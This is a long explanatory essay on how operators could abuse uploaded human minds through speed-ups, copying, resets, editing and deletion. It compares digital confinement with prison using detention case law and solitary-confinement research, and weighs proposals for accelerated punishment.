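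Buying more machines would not be enough to reach a million-fold speed-up. The computer would have to simulate each millisecond of brain activity in one nanosecond, in which light travels only about 30 centimetres. LineShine needs 1.07 microseconds to pass a message across one network link. If the simulation had to wait for one such message per millisecond of brain time, its speed-up could not exceed about 930. Programmers can reduce these waits because signals between distant brain areas take many milliseconds, so a program can send them early, as CerebroSim does. Neurons with short delays between them would still have to sit very close together in the hardware. Nobody knows how to build a machine that packs 10²¹ operations per second into a small enough space, though it may be possible.

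So far, engineers have run only small brain models faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a system that ran a model of a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than real time. Researchers usually report such results as a real-time factor, which *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) defines as computing time divided by the biological time simulated. The cortical circuit's factor was 0.05. Making a mind live through a thousand years in a working day would require a factor of about 0.000001.

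### Copying it

An operator could copy an upload's file and run the copy on a second machine. If the operator ran 1,000 copies at 100 times normal speed for one day, each copy would live through 100 subjective days, for a total of 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

A single upload at a speed-up of 100,000 would also live through 274 years in that day, and would need the same total computing rate. It would remember centuries of mistreatment, whereas none of the 1,000 copies would remember more than 100 days. The total amount of mistreatment is the same if each copy counts separately. The copies would be much easier to run, however, because they don't need to exchange signals and the operator could put them in different buildings. An operator who could never reach a high speed-up might therefore still cause centuries of suffering in a day by running many copies.

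Computer memory would be one of the operator's main costs. The lowest estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the data in a human brain is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 625 terabytes, so 1,000 copies with separate memories would fill 625,000 terabytes. CerebroSim can save space by regenerating its synapses from a random-number formula each time it needs them, because they were random to begin with. A person's synapses hold what that person has learned, so an upload's operator would have to store them.

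Captors sometimes control a prisoner by holding a relative hostage. An operator could control an upload the same way by holding a copy of it hostage, even if the upload had no relatives. The upload would know exactly what its copy feared, but could not check whether the copy was real. Copying also undermines consent. An operator could put the same request to 100 copies in 100 different ways and keep the one that agreed. Similarly, Bostrom and Shulman write that an unusually compliant mind could consent to being multiplied into "an enormous exploited underclass".

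### Resetting it

To reset an upload, the operator replaces its current state with one saved earlier. The upload then remembers nothing that happened in between. An interrogator could try one approach, reset the upload and try another, and the upload would experience each attempt as the first. It could not learn from being tricked or complain afterwards about its treatment. The nearest medical equivalent is a sedative that stops patients from forming memories of an operation, but it doesn't reverse changes to the body or erase memories the patient already has.

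A reset changes only the upload. The date moves on, other people remember what happened and the computer may keep records, so an upload with any honest contact outside could work out that it had lost time. The operator would also lose anything useful that the upload had learned since the save.

In his interview with Live Science, Sandberg left open whether an upload could volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment, knowing that researchers would delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, because some activities are considered unacceptable in science even when the subject consents. The volunteer's consent would be doubtful in any case, because the restored upload would remember agreeing but not the pain, and so might agree again every time someone asked. The copy that felt the pain, and perhaps begged the researchers to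 stop, would have been deleted and could not refuse the next experiment.

### Editing its memories and feelings

Bostrom and Shulman expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and its reward system, which determines what it finds good or bad. An operator with that ability could make an upload adore its owner, forget its children or feel terror for no reason. Lobotomy and forced medication are the closest things people have done to one another, but both are less precise.

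Chomanski imagines a closer case, in which a device hidden in someone's body lets another person change her mood, intelligence and personality, or kill her, by remote control. He thinks it would be permissible to create a person with such a device in her if everyone could be trusted to act justly, and clearly wrong if people were reliably cruel. In the actual world, he finds the answer much less clear, because it depends on what the person with the controls can be expected to do.

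For now, operators would not know which numbers to change, and this protects an upload against this power better than any rule. A memory probably depends on many synapses, each of which also contributes to other memories, so removing one memory without damaging others would be very difficult. Loyalty isn't stored as a single value either. Someone who altered the data without understanding them would be more likely to damage the upload than to make it loyal.

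Copying weakens that protection, because the operator could try an edit on one copy, discard the result and start again from the saved state. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experimenters could use exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that would work on the whole "copy clan". An operator might learn how to change one particular person this way without understanding brains in general. Each failed attempt could injure another mind, and the process might take a lot of computing power, but neither would necessarily deter someone willing to do this.

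### Deleting it

Deleting an upload would be painless if the operator paused it first, much as killing someone under anaesthetic would be. How much the upload loses depends on whether anyone has a backup and how old it is.

Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* is about conscious AI systems but applies equally well to uploads. His character Shriya dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a technician restores her from a backup made in March. She feels as if she fell asleep and woke five months later, and she has to retake her knitting course. If the last backup had been ten years old, she would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, the restored Shriya would probably grow into a different person, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel concludes that death would become a matter of degree. Sandberg's term "partial deaths"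 expresses a similar idea.

An operator could harm an upload without touching the running program. Schwitzgebel imagines a Dr. Evil who deletes Shriya's backup without her noticing. Even if she never needs the backup, he has wronged her by exposing her to a risk of permanent death. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether the wrong is closer to assault or to reckless endangerment.

Deletion is also limited to the files an operator can reach. If a relative, a hospital or a thief has another copy, the upload may survive somewhere the operator doesn't know about.

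### Refusing to let it end

Death limits what anyone can do to a living victim, but an operator could remove that limit for an upload. An upload would not age unless its makers included ageing in the model, and it could not stop its own program unless the operator had given it the means. If it erased itself, the operator could load a backup. The nearest equivalents are force-feeding a prisoner on hunger strike and keeping a patient on life support after she has refused it, though both end when the body fails.

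An operator could harm an uploaded mind without being cruel. In the talk Gizmodo reported, Sandberg said that emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" and be unable to express their wishes, perhaps because of a flawed scan. He asked when anyone should shut them down, and whether the alternative was to store them indefinitely. An operator who feared being charged with killing a damaged upload could keep it running for decades.

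The same article proposes a list of rights for humanlike emulations, including a right not to be shut down against one's will. It doesn't include an explicit right to be shut down on request, which an upload would have to derive from the more general right of self-determination. In a bad enough situation, the right to be shut down might matter more to an upload than the right not to be. But an upload that asked to be deleted could be in temporary despair, and doctors who receive requests to die from patients look for treatable causes. Pausing the upload would stop its suffering while somebody decided whether to delete it.

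No operator could keep an upload running forever, because hardware wears out, companies go bankrupt and electricity costs money. At real-time speed, holding an upload captive for 1,000 years would require an institution that lasted 1,000 years. Running the upload much faster removes that safeguard, since it could experience all 1,000 years before anyone outside had reason to intervene.

### Could the suffering accumulate without limit?

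Speed-ups and restored backups could let an operator run an uploaded mind for 1,000 years of computation, but the person would not necessarily be in torment throughout. Nobody knows what a human mind would be like after that long, since the longest human life on record lasted 122 years. An upload isolated or in pain for many years might become psychotic, unresponsive or unable to understand what was happening to it. It would probably also forget much of the early period, as people do.

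A mind that broke down into confusion could still be frightened or in pain. But an operator who wanted the original person to understand her punishment, or to keep dreading the next century of it, would no longer have that person in the machine.

The operator could prevent a breakdown by resetting the upload before it happened. With a reset after every subjective year, he could run 1,000 years of torment and the upload would start each year sane. Each reset would also erase the memory, exhaustion and hopelessness that had built up. The total suffering could still be enormous, but the upload would never feel the despair of remembering more than one year of it.

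The operator could escape this trade-off only by using the third kind of power, editing, to repair the damage while leaving the memories and the misery in place. That may be impossible if the memories cause the damage. An early emulation that could not form lasting memories of its captivity could still be in pain at every moment.

### Stealing a mind file

An upload with a kind operator would still be in danger from anyone who could break into the operator's computers. Bostrom and Shulman write that with digital minds, software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Copying an upload would be harder to notice than kidnapping a person, because no one would go missing. The original upload would stay where it was and might never learn that another instance with the same memories and fears was running elsewhere.

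The theft of an uploaded mind would be harder to remedy than the theft of money. Nobody can refund a mind the way a bank refunds a stolen deposit, and an upload can't make the stolen file useless by changing who it is, the way a person changes a leaked password. Recovering the file would not help much either, because the owner could never be sure that the thief had kept no copy. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* is therefore too reassuring when it compares an upload to money in a bank, which is also electronic and which people trust institutions to keep safe even though the institutions sometimes fail.

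The same article describes encryption, a remote location-finder and "a self-erase function in case it gets stolen" as desirable. Encryption could make a stolen file unreadable unless the thief also got the key. The self-erase function is a weaker protection, because it could work only while the program was running, and the thief might have another copy. An attacker could also trigger the function, deliberately or by mistake, and kill the upload.

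The size of the file would give some protection against theft. At the lowest estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, sending a mind over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take nearly six days, during which a careful operator might notice. An employee could avoid the network by copying the file onto hard drives. The thief would then need a computer that could run the upload. If that took a machine like LineShine, few criminals could manage it, but a thief could store the file and wait for computers to get cheaper.

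A thief could also steal the computing power needed to run an upload. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the dangers of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can enforce their rights over processor time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. They are concerned with human geopolitics, but the point matters at least as much to an upload, because a thief who could take over other people's machines could both capture an upload and run it on them.

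Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether developers should publish emulation software openly. They think openness would make emulation safer if the host computers can be secured, but could make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean towards the first view and tentatively recommend open research. Researchers could publish the program that runs emulations, so that anyone could look for its flaws, without releasing anyone's uploaded mind.

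### What digital existence could make safer

Several of these powers would protect an upload if the upload held them itself. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, which discusses the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, gives faster thinking and repeated copying as reasons why uploads might become very powerful. But whoever controls the hardware would decide how these abilities are used, and an operator could use them to torment uploads. Sandberg has suggested that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their physical body.

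Backups could protect an upload from accidents and murder better than any living person is protected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an upload has five backups, each with an independent 1% chance per year of being destroyed. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. But backups can also be stolen. If each has a 1% chance per year of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5% in a single year and about 92% over 50 years. Adding backups therefore lowers the risk of death but raises the risk of capture, so the number an upload wanted would depend on which it feared more.

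A saved state might also help against tampering. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier version of a digital mind could observe the effects of a later edit and approve or veto it. An upload edited to be devoted to its operator would not object to the change, but the earlier version could. The safeguard works only if someone other than the operator keeps the earlier version and has the power to act on its decision.

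An operator could also spare an upload pain in ways that a biological body doesn't allow. Sandberg proposes giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. People need pain to warn them of injury, but an upload whose virtual body cannot be injured would need it much less. If the upload could switch off its own pain, and nobody else could switch it back on, a torturer would lose the most direct way of hurting it. The torturer could still use fear, grief or loneliness. Removing those as well might leave the upload unable to care about anyone, and few people would accept that for the sake of safety.

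Being able to leave would be the most valuable protection, because it addresses the dependence in Vrousalis's definition. An upload that could move to another host at any time would no longer depend on one operator for everything it needed. Bostrom and Shulman think moving between computers could count as survival and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. Chomanski would go further and have protection companies, or even countries, compete for uploads as paying customers. He assumes uploads could earn money and that an abused upload would be a potential customer for a rival.

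An operator intent on abuse would not connect the upload to anything it could use to escape. Unlike a person who escapes physically, an upload that moved to a new host could leave a copy of itself behind, because moving a file means copying it and then deleting the original. The upload at the new host cannot tell from the inside whether the old operator deleted the original. If the operator did not, one instance has escaped and another, with the same memory of deciding to leave, is still held by the old operator.

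## How would confinement in a computer compare with prison?

An upload's complete dependence on its host machine would not alone amount to imprisonment. A patient on a ventilator depends just as completely on a hospital, and nobody considers her imprisoned. Lawyers have had to distinguish dependence from imprisonment for people in psychiatric clinics and care homes, who may rely on the same staff who can lock them in. Their tests are a useful guide to when hosting an upload becomes imprisonment.

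Eldergill (2019), in *Are all incapacitated people confined in a hospital, care home*, separates loss of autonomy from loss of liberty with a "but-for" test, based on what a person could do, and wishes to do, if nobody interfered. A patient who stays in bed because of her lungs has lost autonomy, whereas a prisoner kept in his cell by a locked door has lost liberty. The test is harder to apply to an upload, because the operator decides what the upload can do. An upload with no network connection might be unable to leave because it lacks the ability, like the patient, or because the operator is confining it, like the prisoner.

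### How courts decide whether someone is detained

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to liberty. In *Storck v Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a woman whose father had taken her, at 18, to a private psychiatric clinic in Bremen. The clinic kept her in a locked ward for about 20 months. Staff restrained her when she tried to flee, and the police brought her back when she once got out. Mental Health Law Online's *Storck v Germany* gives the three elements that lawyers have since taken from the judgment:

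1. The person is confined to a particular restricted place for more than a negligible time.
2. The person has not validly consented.
3. The state bears some responsibility.

The German government argued that the woman had consented, since she had come to the clinic with her father. The court answered that her attempts to escape showed she had not, and that a contract between her father and the clinic could not have authorised her detention against her will. Similarly, the original might sign an agreement before the scan that the upload later rejects. The original's position differs somewhat from the father's, because the upload would remember signing. Still, the court held that people do not lose the protection of Article 5 merely because they gave themselves up to be detained.

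The court held Germany responsible even though the clinic was private. The police had returned the woman by force, the German courts had read her compensation claims too narrowly, and the state had a duty to supervise such clinics. The court also held that states must take reasonable steps to prevent detention that their authorities know or should know about. That duty would cover a company that openly hosted uploads more easily than a secret server.

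The UK Supreme Court tried to simplify the first element in the 2014 *Cheshire West* case. Lady Hale's majority judgment held that people were confined if they were under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) explains that people were "not free to leave" if those in charge would stop them from leaving permanently, even if they had never asked to go. People could be confined even if they were content, the home was ordinary and the purpose was kind.

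That is no longer the law, because seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026. Under *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), judges must now weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, with no single factor decisive. In difficult cases, they may compare the person's situation with a prison cell. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, list further factors from the judgment, including how isolated the person is, whether they object, how normal the setting is and, when the setting is very unlike a cell, the purpose of the restrictions.

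The court also loosened the meaning of consent. People who lack the legal capacity to choose where they live can still consent if they have a basic understanding of their circumstances and show that they accept them. But judges should not infer consent where there is serious doubt, according to the judgment quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*.

Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an early ruling that shows how much has changed. It concerned a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism who lived under continuous supervision, with restricted access to the community and staff who physically redirected him when necessary. The judge found that the man did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent, but held that he had not lost his liberty, because the restrictions protected him and his life was fairly normal for someone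 with his needs. Courts are still working out the limits of the new approach. In October 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* presented another case, *TW v Worcestershire County Council*, as a "worked example".

Three charities, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, called the June ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’* reports their fear that fewer people will get independent reviews and advocates. The justices thought that a need for reviews did not justify broadening the definition of detention. Their position is reasonable for care homes, which have other forms of inspection, but it would work less well for uploads, because an operator could control most of the evidence about an upload's wishes and living conditions.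 A simple test that automatically brought in an outside reviewer would reduce reliance on the operator's account.

### Three uploads

Suppose a court accepted that Article 5 protects an upload whose operator monitors everything it does but will transfer it to another host whenever it asks. The upload would be under continuous supervision and control but free to leave, so it would not be a prisoner under either the old test or the new one.

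An upload that is formally free to leave could still be stuck if no other host would take it or if it could not afford the move, but nobody would have detained it. If the operator caused the problem, for instance by storing the upload in a format that no other host could run, the operator would be detaining it. If the operator secretly kept running the instance that a transfer leaves behind, that instance would still be detained.

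An upload might live in a pleasant virtual town, with friends and a sea view, but have no way to leave. Under *Cheshire West* this would plainly have been detention, since in Lady Hale's words "a gilded cage is still a cage". New Law Journal's *Safeguards under strain* says that judges must now look more closely at whether the occupant considers it a cage. If the upload knew what the town was, liked it and had a realistic chance to object, a judge would probably find that it had consented.

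An upload that believed it was still a living person in an ordinary town would have no complaint either, but a judge could infer very little from its contentment. It would lack the basic understanding of its circumstances needed to consent, and an operator might have edited it to be content. The Supreme Court treated sedatives as relevant where they could suppress a person's objections, and reducing an upload's restlessness would have the same effect. A judge would therefore need to know the history of changes to the upload before relying on what it said.

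In *Re AR*, the judge compared the restrictions with what someone with AR's needs would ordinarily require. The operator might cite the case and argue that the town exists to protect the upload from thieves, but an upload with a normal adult mind would not need constant supervision, and the operator could guard the server without refusing to let the upload leave.

The hardest confinement to bear may be that of an upload that is awake and alone, with nothing to see, hear or read. A judge would count its isolation and lack of social contact towards a finding of detention. The place of confinement is obvious in a prison but would be difficult to identify here. Because the upload would have no surroundings, a judge would have to treat the host machine as the place, or treat the absence of any space as the smallest possible cell. Either seems better than concluding that the upload could not be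 confined because it had no surroundings.

The operator's best defence would be that the upload is incapable of leaving. The Supreme Court said that people who are unconscious, or too profoundly disabled to form the idea of leaving, lose no liberty, because nobody is preventing them from doing anything. This defence fails for an upload that is awake, remembers life outside and wants to return to it. It is more plausible for a paused upload, which wants nothing while paused. But patients are usually unconscious because of illness or injury, whereas the operator paused the upload, and sedating a kidnapped person does not end the kidnapping.

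The justices also accepted that a state may have to provide a wheelchair or other aid to someone who could leave with help. An operator might likewise have to give an upload a network connection. If so, the operator could not escape responsibility simply by building an upload with no means of leaving.

### What isolation does to prisoners

Nobody has isolated an emulated brain, so the nearest evidence comes from prisoners. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) analysed medical records from 244,699 stays in New York City's jails between January 2010 and January 2013. Inmates harmed themselves 2,182 times. Doctors judged 103 of these acts potentially fatal, and seven people died. The 7.3% of stays that included solitary confinement accounted for 53.3% of the self-harm. After adjustment for mental illness, age, gender, ethnicity and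 length of stay, the odds of self-harm were 6.89 times as high for inmates who had been in solitary.

It is harder to say how much of this self-harm solitary confinement caused. Self-harm peaked shortly before inmates entered solitary, while they waited days or weeks for a cell. Many told jail clinicians that they would do anything to avoid solitary, and self-harm could get them moved to a therapeutic unit instead. The dread of isolation was therefore part of the harm. Kaba and colleagues also compared inmates' days in solitary with their other days, but the paper's text and table give opposite results. According to the text, the rate of self-harm was 2.1 times that of inmates never sent to solitary during days in solitary, and 6.6 times on other days. The table reverses these figures.

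Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. For example, the systematic review *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* gives the odds ratio for self-harm as 10.15, but that figure applies only to adults without a serious mental illness.

*Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm* reports self-harm in 4.2% of 2,503 adolescent jail stays before New York banned solitary confinement for adolescents and 3.4% of 2,100 stays afterwards, though other things in the jails may also have changed. Exposure to solitary raised the adjusted hazard of self-harm by a factor of 1.51. This is much less than the difference in Kaba's study, but the populations and methods differed. Among adults, the suicide rate in New York State's solitary units from 2015 to 2019 was more than five times that of the general prison population, according to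 the Vera Institute's brief *The impacts of solitary confinement*.

The effects of solitary confinement may last after release. *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) linked the prison records of 229,274 people released in North Carolina between 2000 and 2015 to death records. The study adjusted for age, sex, race, earlier imprisonment, type of conviction, mental health treatment and time served. In the first year after release, people who had spent any time in solitary were 24% more likely to die than those who had not, including 78% more likely to die by suicide and 54% more likely to die by homicide. In the first two weeks, their risk of a fatal opioid overdose was more than twice as high.

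The absolute differences were small. The unadjusted death rate was about 7.2 per 1,000 person-years in the solitary group and 6.6 in the other group. Prisons also don't choose people for solitary at random, and Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues had no data on why each person was placed there. Someone already in danger from other prisoners might be more likely both to enter protective isolation and to be killed after release.

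A study in Colorado seemed to contradict the usual view that isolation steadily worsens prisoners' mental health. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 male prisoners for a year and tested them roughly every three months. Some were in long-term segregation, some in the general prison population and some in a prison for people with psychiatric needs. In all three groups, symptoms improved a little at first and then stayed fairly level.

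Critics, including the psychologist Craig Haney and the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian, argued that the groups were not properly separate. Men in the comparison groups spent time in punishment cells during the study, and many of the segregated men had already been in isolation before their first test. If most of the damage happened in the first weeks, the researchers would have counted it as part of the men's starting condition. The study also relied heavily on questionnaires, and prisoners may hide distress from anyone connected with the prison. A year is also fairly short by Colorado's standards. A 2012 report by the state's corrections department, cited by The Journalist's Resource, found that prisoners had spent an average of 19.5 months in isolation.

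Meta-analyses have not settled how much harm solitary confinement does. Robert Morgan and colleagues concluded in 2016 that its average psychological effects were small to moderate, and similar to those of imprisonment generally. Mimosa Luigi and colleagues found in 2020 that it was associated with more psychological symptoms, self-harm and deaths, especially suicides. These conclusions are closer than they look, because an average can conceal severe harm to a minority of people. Stephenson, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, still describe the high-quality evidence on solitary confinement and self-harm as limited.

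### When the senses have nothing to do

An upload without input might have nothing to see, hear or taste, whereas a prisoner in solitary still has walls to look at, noises to hear and meals to eat. The closest research began in the early 1950s in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University. His colleagues paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed, wearing frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs, while a machine hummed. Most gave up within a few days. They had trouble concentrating, and many hallucinated, seeing anything from simple patterns to complete scenes.

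Part of this effect came from what volunteers expected. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Those who had first signed an alarming release form and received a "panic button" showed more of the supposed symptoms of sensory deprivation than a control group did. People also pay to float in dark tanks of warm salt water, and many find it relaxing. A volunteer who can leave at any time is in a very different situation from a captive who does not know when, or whether, the darkness will end.

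None of these experiments removed all sensation. The students could feel the mattress, their own breathing and their hunger, and they had breaks for meals and the toilet. An operator could remove all of an upload's sensations at once. This might be much worse than anything the students at McGill experienced, or the emulated brain might drift into something like sleep and so suffer less than an observer would suppose.

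### What might carry over to an emulated brain

The psychological effects of isolation are the most likely to carry over to an upload. Loneliness, boredom, fear and dread all depend on brain processes that a faithful emulation would reproduce. If isolated people hallucinate because their visual system keeps working without input, an isolated upload could hallucinate too. A faithful upload would also remember being with other people and know what it was missing.

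Other effects depend on a body. Prisoners in isolation lose exercise, daylight and often sleep. Stress also makes their adrenal glands release hormones that act on the brain, so long-term stress might take a different course in an emulation that left out those glands. The overdose deaths in North Carolina depended on the body's tolerance to drugs, and the homicides required other people who could reach the victim, so we can infer little about uploads from either figure.

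Suicide and self-harm are harder to classify, because the despair behind them could carry over to an upload even if the means did not. Inmates in Kaba's study mostly cut themselves, used ligatures, swallowed objects or took overdoses. An upload without a virtual body could do none of these things, so the absence of self-harm would not show that it was well. It would also lose a form of protest, since jail staff cannot easily ignore an injured inmate. An operator could leave an upload without any way to show distress.

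The prisoners studied were also an unusual group. People in solitary are often young, mentally ill or involved in violence, and they have already gone through arrest and imprisonment. An upload who had been a contented retired teacher might be more resilient than the average inmate, or less prepared for captivity. The prison studies are good evidence that isolation is dangerous for some people, but they can't be used to quantify the danger to an upload.

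### Prison and digital confinement compared

| | Prison | Digital confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A cell and sometimes a yard | Whatever the operator simulates, from open countryside to nothing |
| Contact | Staff, other prisoners, visits and letters, with very little of this in solitary | Only what the operator allows, and the upload may not know whether it is real |
| Duration | Limited by the sentence and by human lifespan | Limited by hardware and money, and the upload's time may differ from time outside |
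| Bodily needs | Food, warmth, sleep and medical care | Electricity and maintenance, with hunger or tiredness only if the model includes them |
| Visibility to outsiders | A known building, with staff, visitors and inspectors | A program that may look like any other from outside |
| Escape | The person gets out and leaves nobody behind | The file reaches another host, but an instance may remain |
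| Release | The person returns to society, possibly with lasting damage | The upload needs a willing host and an end to every captive copy |
| Death | Ends the confinement | Ends it only if nobody restores a backup |

Very long isolation would not be new with uploads, because prisons already impose it. Cloud, Drucker and colleagues (2015) write in *Public Health and Solitary Confinement in the United States* that American "supermax" prisons isolate tens of thousands of people, sometimes for decades. A 2017 survey cited by Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues found that 25 US prison systems held more than 3,500 people who had been in isolation for over three years, 67% of them for over six years.

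Bodily needs give prisoners some protection. Someone has to bring food and call a doctor, so even a badly treated prisoner is likely to see another person. These visits also make isolation expensive. According to The Journalist's Resource, a medium-security federal prisoner in the United States cost about $57 a day in ordinary accommodation and $78 in a segregated unit, while the most restrictive units could cost $216. For an upload, isolation might be both the cruellest and the cheapest option, because the operator would save the computing power needed to provide a world, visitors and conversation.

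Release would also be more complicated than release from prison, because copies of the mind might remain confined. A court order to free one running copy could leave another in the same conditions.

### Fifteen days by which clock?

The United Nations revised its minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners in 2015 and named them after Nelson Mandela, who had spent 27 years in prison. The Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit solitary confinement that is indefinite or lasts more than 15 consecutive days. They are not a treaty, but courts and prison reformers often use them as a standard.

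Juan Méndez, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, had proposed the 15-day limit in 2011, arguing that some psychological harm might become irreversible after that point. The North Carolina data do not show a sudden change there, so the limit is best understood as a practical cutoff for a risk that rises gradually. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues, who divided the stays at 14 days, found that compared with people who had spent no time in solitary, those with shorter periods there were 17% more likely to die in the year after release, and those with longer periods were 34% more likely. For suicide, the increases were 72% and 81%.

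An operator who changed an upload's speed would make it unclear what 15 days meant. The two ways of counting diverge quickly:

| Speed of the upload | Outside time for 15 subjective days | Subjective time in 15 outside days |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of real time | 150 days | 1.5 days |
| Real time | 15 days | 15 days |
| 100 times real time | 3.6 hours | about 4 years |
| 1,000 times real time | about 22 minutes | about 41 years |
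| 1,000,000 times real time | 1.3 seconds | about 41,000 years |

The limit on isolation should be measured in subjective time, because the harm it is meant to prevent comes from being alone and aware of it. If the limit were measured by an outside clock, an operator could isolate an upload running 1,000 times faster than normal for 41 subjective years without breaking the rule. A slowed upload would reach the limit too early, perhaps after experiencing only a day and a half of isolation.

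Outside time still matters for other harms. An upload running at one-tenth of real time would reach its fifteenth day of isolation after five months of outside time, and by then its friends might believe it was dead. A separate limit, measured in outside time, on how long an operator may keep an upload from the outside world would address such losses, including those of a paused upload.

Courts would have trouble keeping up with a sped-up upload. Article 5 entitles a detained person to have a court decide "speedily" whether the detention is lawful. If a hearing took place one week after an application, an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience the wait as about 19 years. A judge could order the operator to pause the upload or slow it to real time as soon as someone applied. Pausing would stop the isolation but prolong the upload's absence from other people's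 lives.

The requirement for human contact would limit speed-ups more than the 15-day rule would. If an upload had to have at least two hours of conversation with living people in every 24 hours of subjective time, it would have to run at about real time during those conversations. Even if the other 22 hours took almost no outside time, each subjective day would last at least two outside hours, so the average speed-up could not exceed 12. Conversation with other uploads running at the same speed would avoid this limit, if it counted as human contact. An operator should not be able to satisfy the rule with a program that only imitates a person.

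An operator could also evade a limit on consecutive days of isolation by resetting the upload. The operator could isolate it for 14 subjective days, restore it to its state on the first day and begin again. After 26 runs, the operator would have run 364 days of isolation, but the upload would never remember more than 14. The limit should therefore count all the isolated time an operator runs from the same saved state, including time the upload doesn't remember.

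The operator could instead make 26 copies and isolate each once for 14 days. A prison that did this to 26 different people would comply with the 15-day limit. Yet if the conditions were identical, the copies would have the same experiences as the reset upload, only simultaneously instead of in sequence. Forbidding the resets but allowing the copies would be arbitrary, so a rule for uploads would need to cap total isolation across all instances as well as limit it for each one.

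## Who would have a reason to abuse an uploaded mind?

An operator who could put an upload through decades of isolation in two weeks would still need a reason. Running an upload would cost money, and most people are not sadists. A few operators might want the suffering itself, as revenge or entertainment. Many more would want work, information or a safe product, and might cause suffering in the process. Profitable abuse is easier to predict than abuse for enjoyment, because ordinary people and companies respond to money.

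### A thousand-year sentence

Punishment is the one motive that might lead a government to make an upload suffer openly and on purpose. The philosopher Rebecca Roache raised the possibility in *Enhanced punishment* (2013), on the day a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka, whom they had starved and beaten to death. They would serve at least 30 years, which Roache called "almost laughably inadequate". She considered four technologies that might make such a sentence harsher without making it inhumane: longer lifespans, ways of slowing a prisoner's sense of time, robot guards and uploading. A sped-up upload could experience a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours, and a few more hours would allow for centuries of rehabilitation. Roache also doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether scanning a criminal would transfer him to a computer,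 copy him or kill him.

The idea became notorious in March 2014, after the magazine Aeon interviewed Roache with her colleagues Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. In the excerpt that Gizmodo Australia republished, the interviewer asked whether it would be unethical to make a child's murderer experience 1,000 years in jail. Roache talked about drugs that distort the sense of time, then questioned ordinary prison, suggesting that locking someone up for most of the only life he will have may seem humane only because we are used to it. A critic in The New Atlantis called the idea a "cartoon supervillain proposal", and some newspapers described Roache as a scientist who was developing it.

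Roache gave the best-known account of an accelerated sentence, but in *The future of punishment* (2014) she replied that she endorsed none of these punishments and wanted people to examine them before any justice system adopted them unthinkingly. She accepted a reader's complaint that her first post had been emotional and had not made this clear. She has not rejected retribution altogether, and says in The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* that she doesn't think we can get away from the idea that people deserve punishment.

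A government might be tempted to upload prisoners to save money. The same interview puts the annual cost of a British prisoner at more than £30,000, so a 30-year term costs more than £900,000. An upload running a million times faster would serve those 30 years in about 16 minutes. If the computing cost less than the prison, a finance ministry would have a reason to speed up ordinary sentences, a more realistic temptation than imposing a 1,000-year term.

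But the offender would be free again the same day, so the sentence would not keep a dangerous person away from the public. It might deter people who believed in it, and might satisfy a wish for retribution. Sandberg, commenting on a later post, found rehabilitation and public protection far more plausible reasons for punishment, and pointed out that neither benefits from extra suffering.

### Would such a sentence be just?

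Retributive punishment is supposed to be proportionate to the crime. Roache thinks this is a problem for its supporters, because rules against inhumane treatment may prevent courts from punishing a child's torturers as severely as the crime seems to deserve. David Wallace replied to her first post that whips, racks and starvation diets could already make punishment severe enough. Britain has rejected them on the principle that the state should not inflict so much suffering on anyone, whatever they have done, and a new technology does not change that principle. Roache answered that some punishments might be harsher than today's harshest sentences without being inhumane. In Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies argues that 1,000 years of simulated hard labour would be far too severe to qualify, because the psychological damage would amount to torture.

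Even someone who wanted the punishment to match the crime would struggle to justify a 1,000-year sentence. Daniel Pelka suffered for months and lost perhaps 80 years of life, and 1,000 years is more than 12 times as long.

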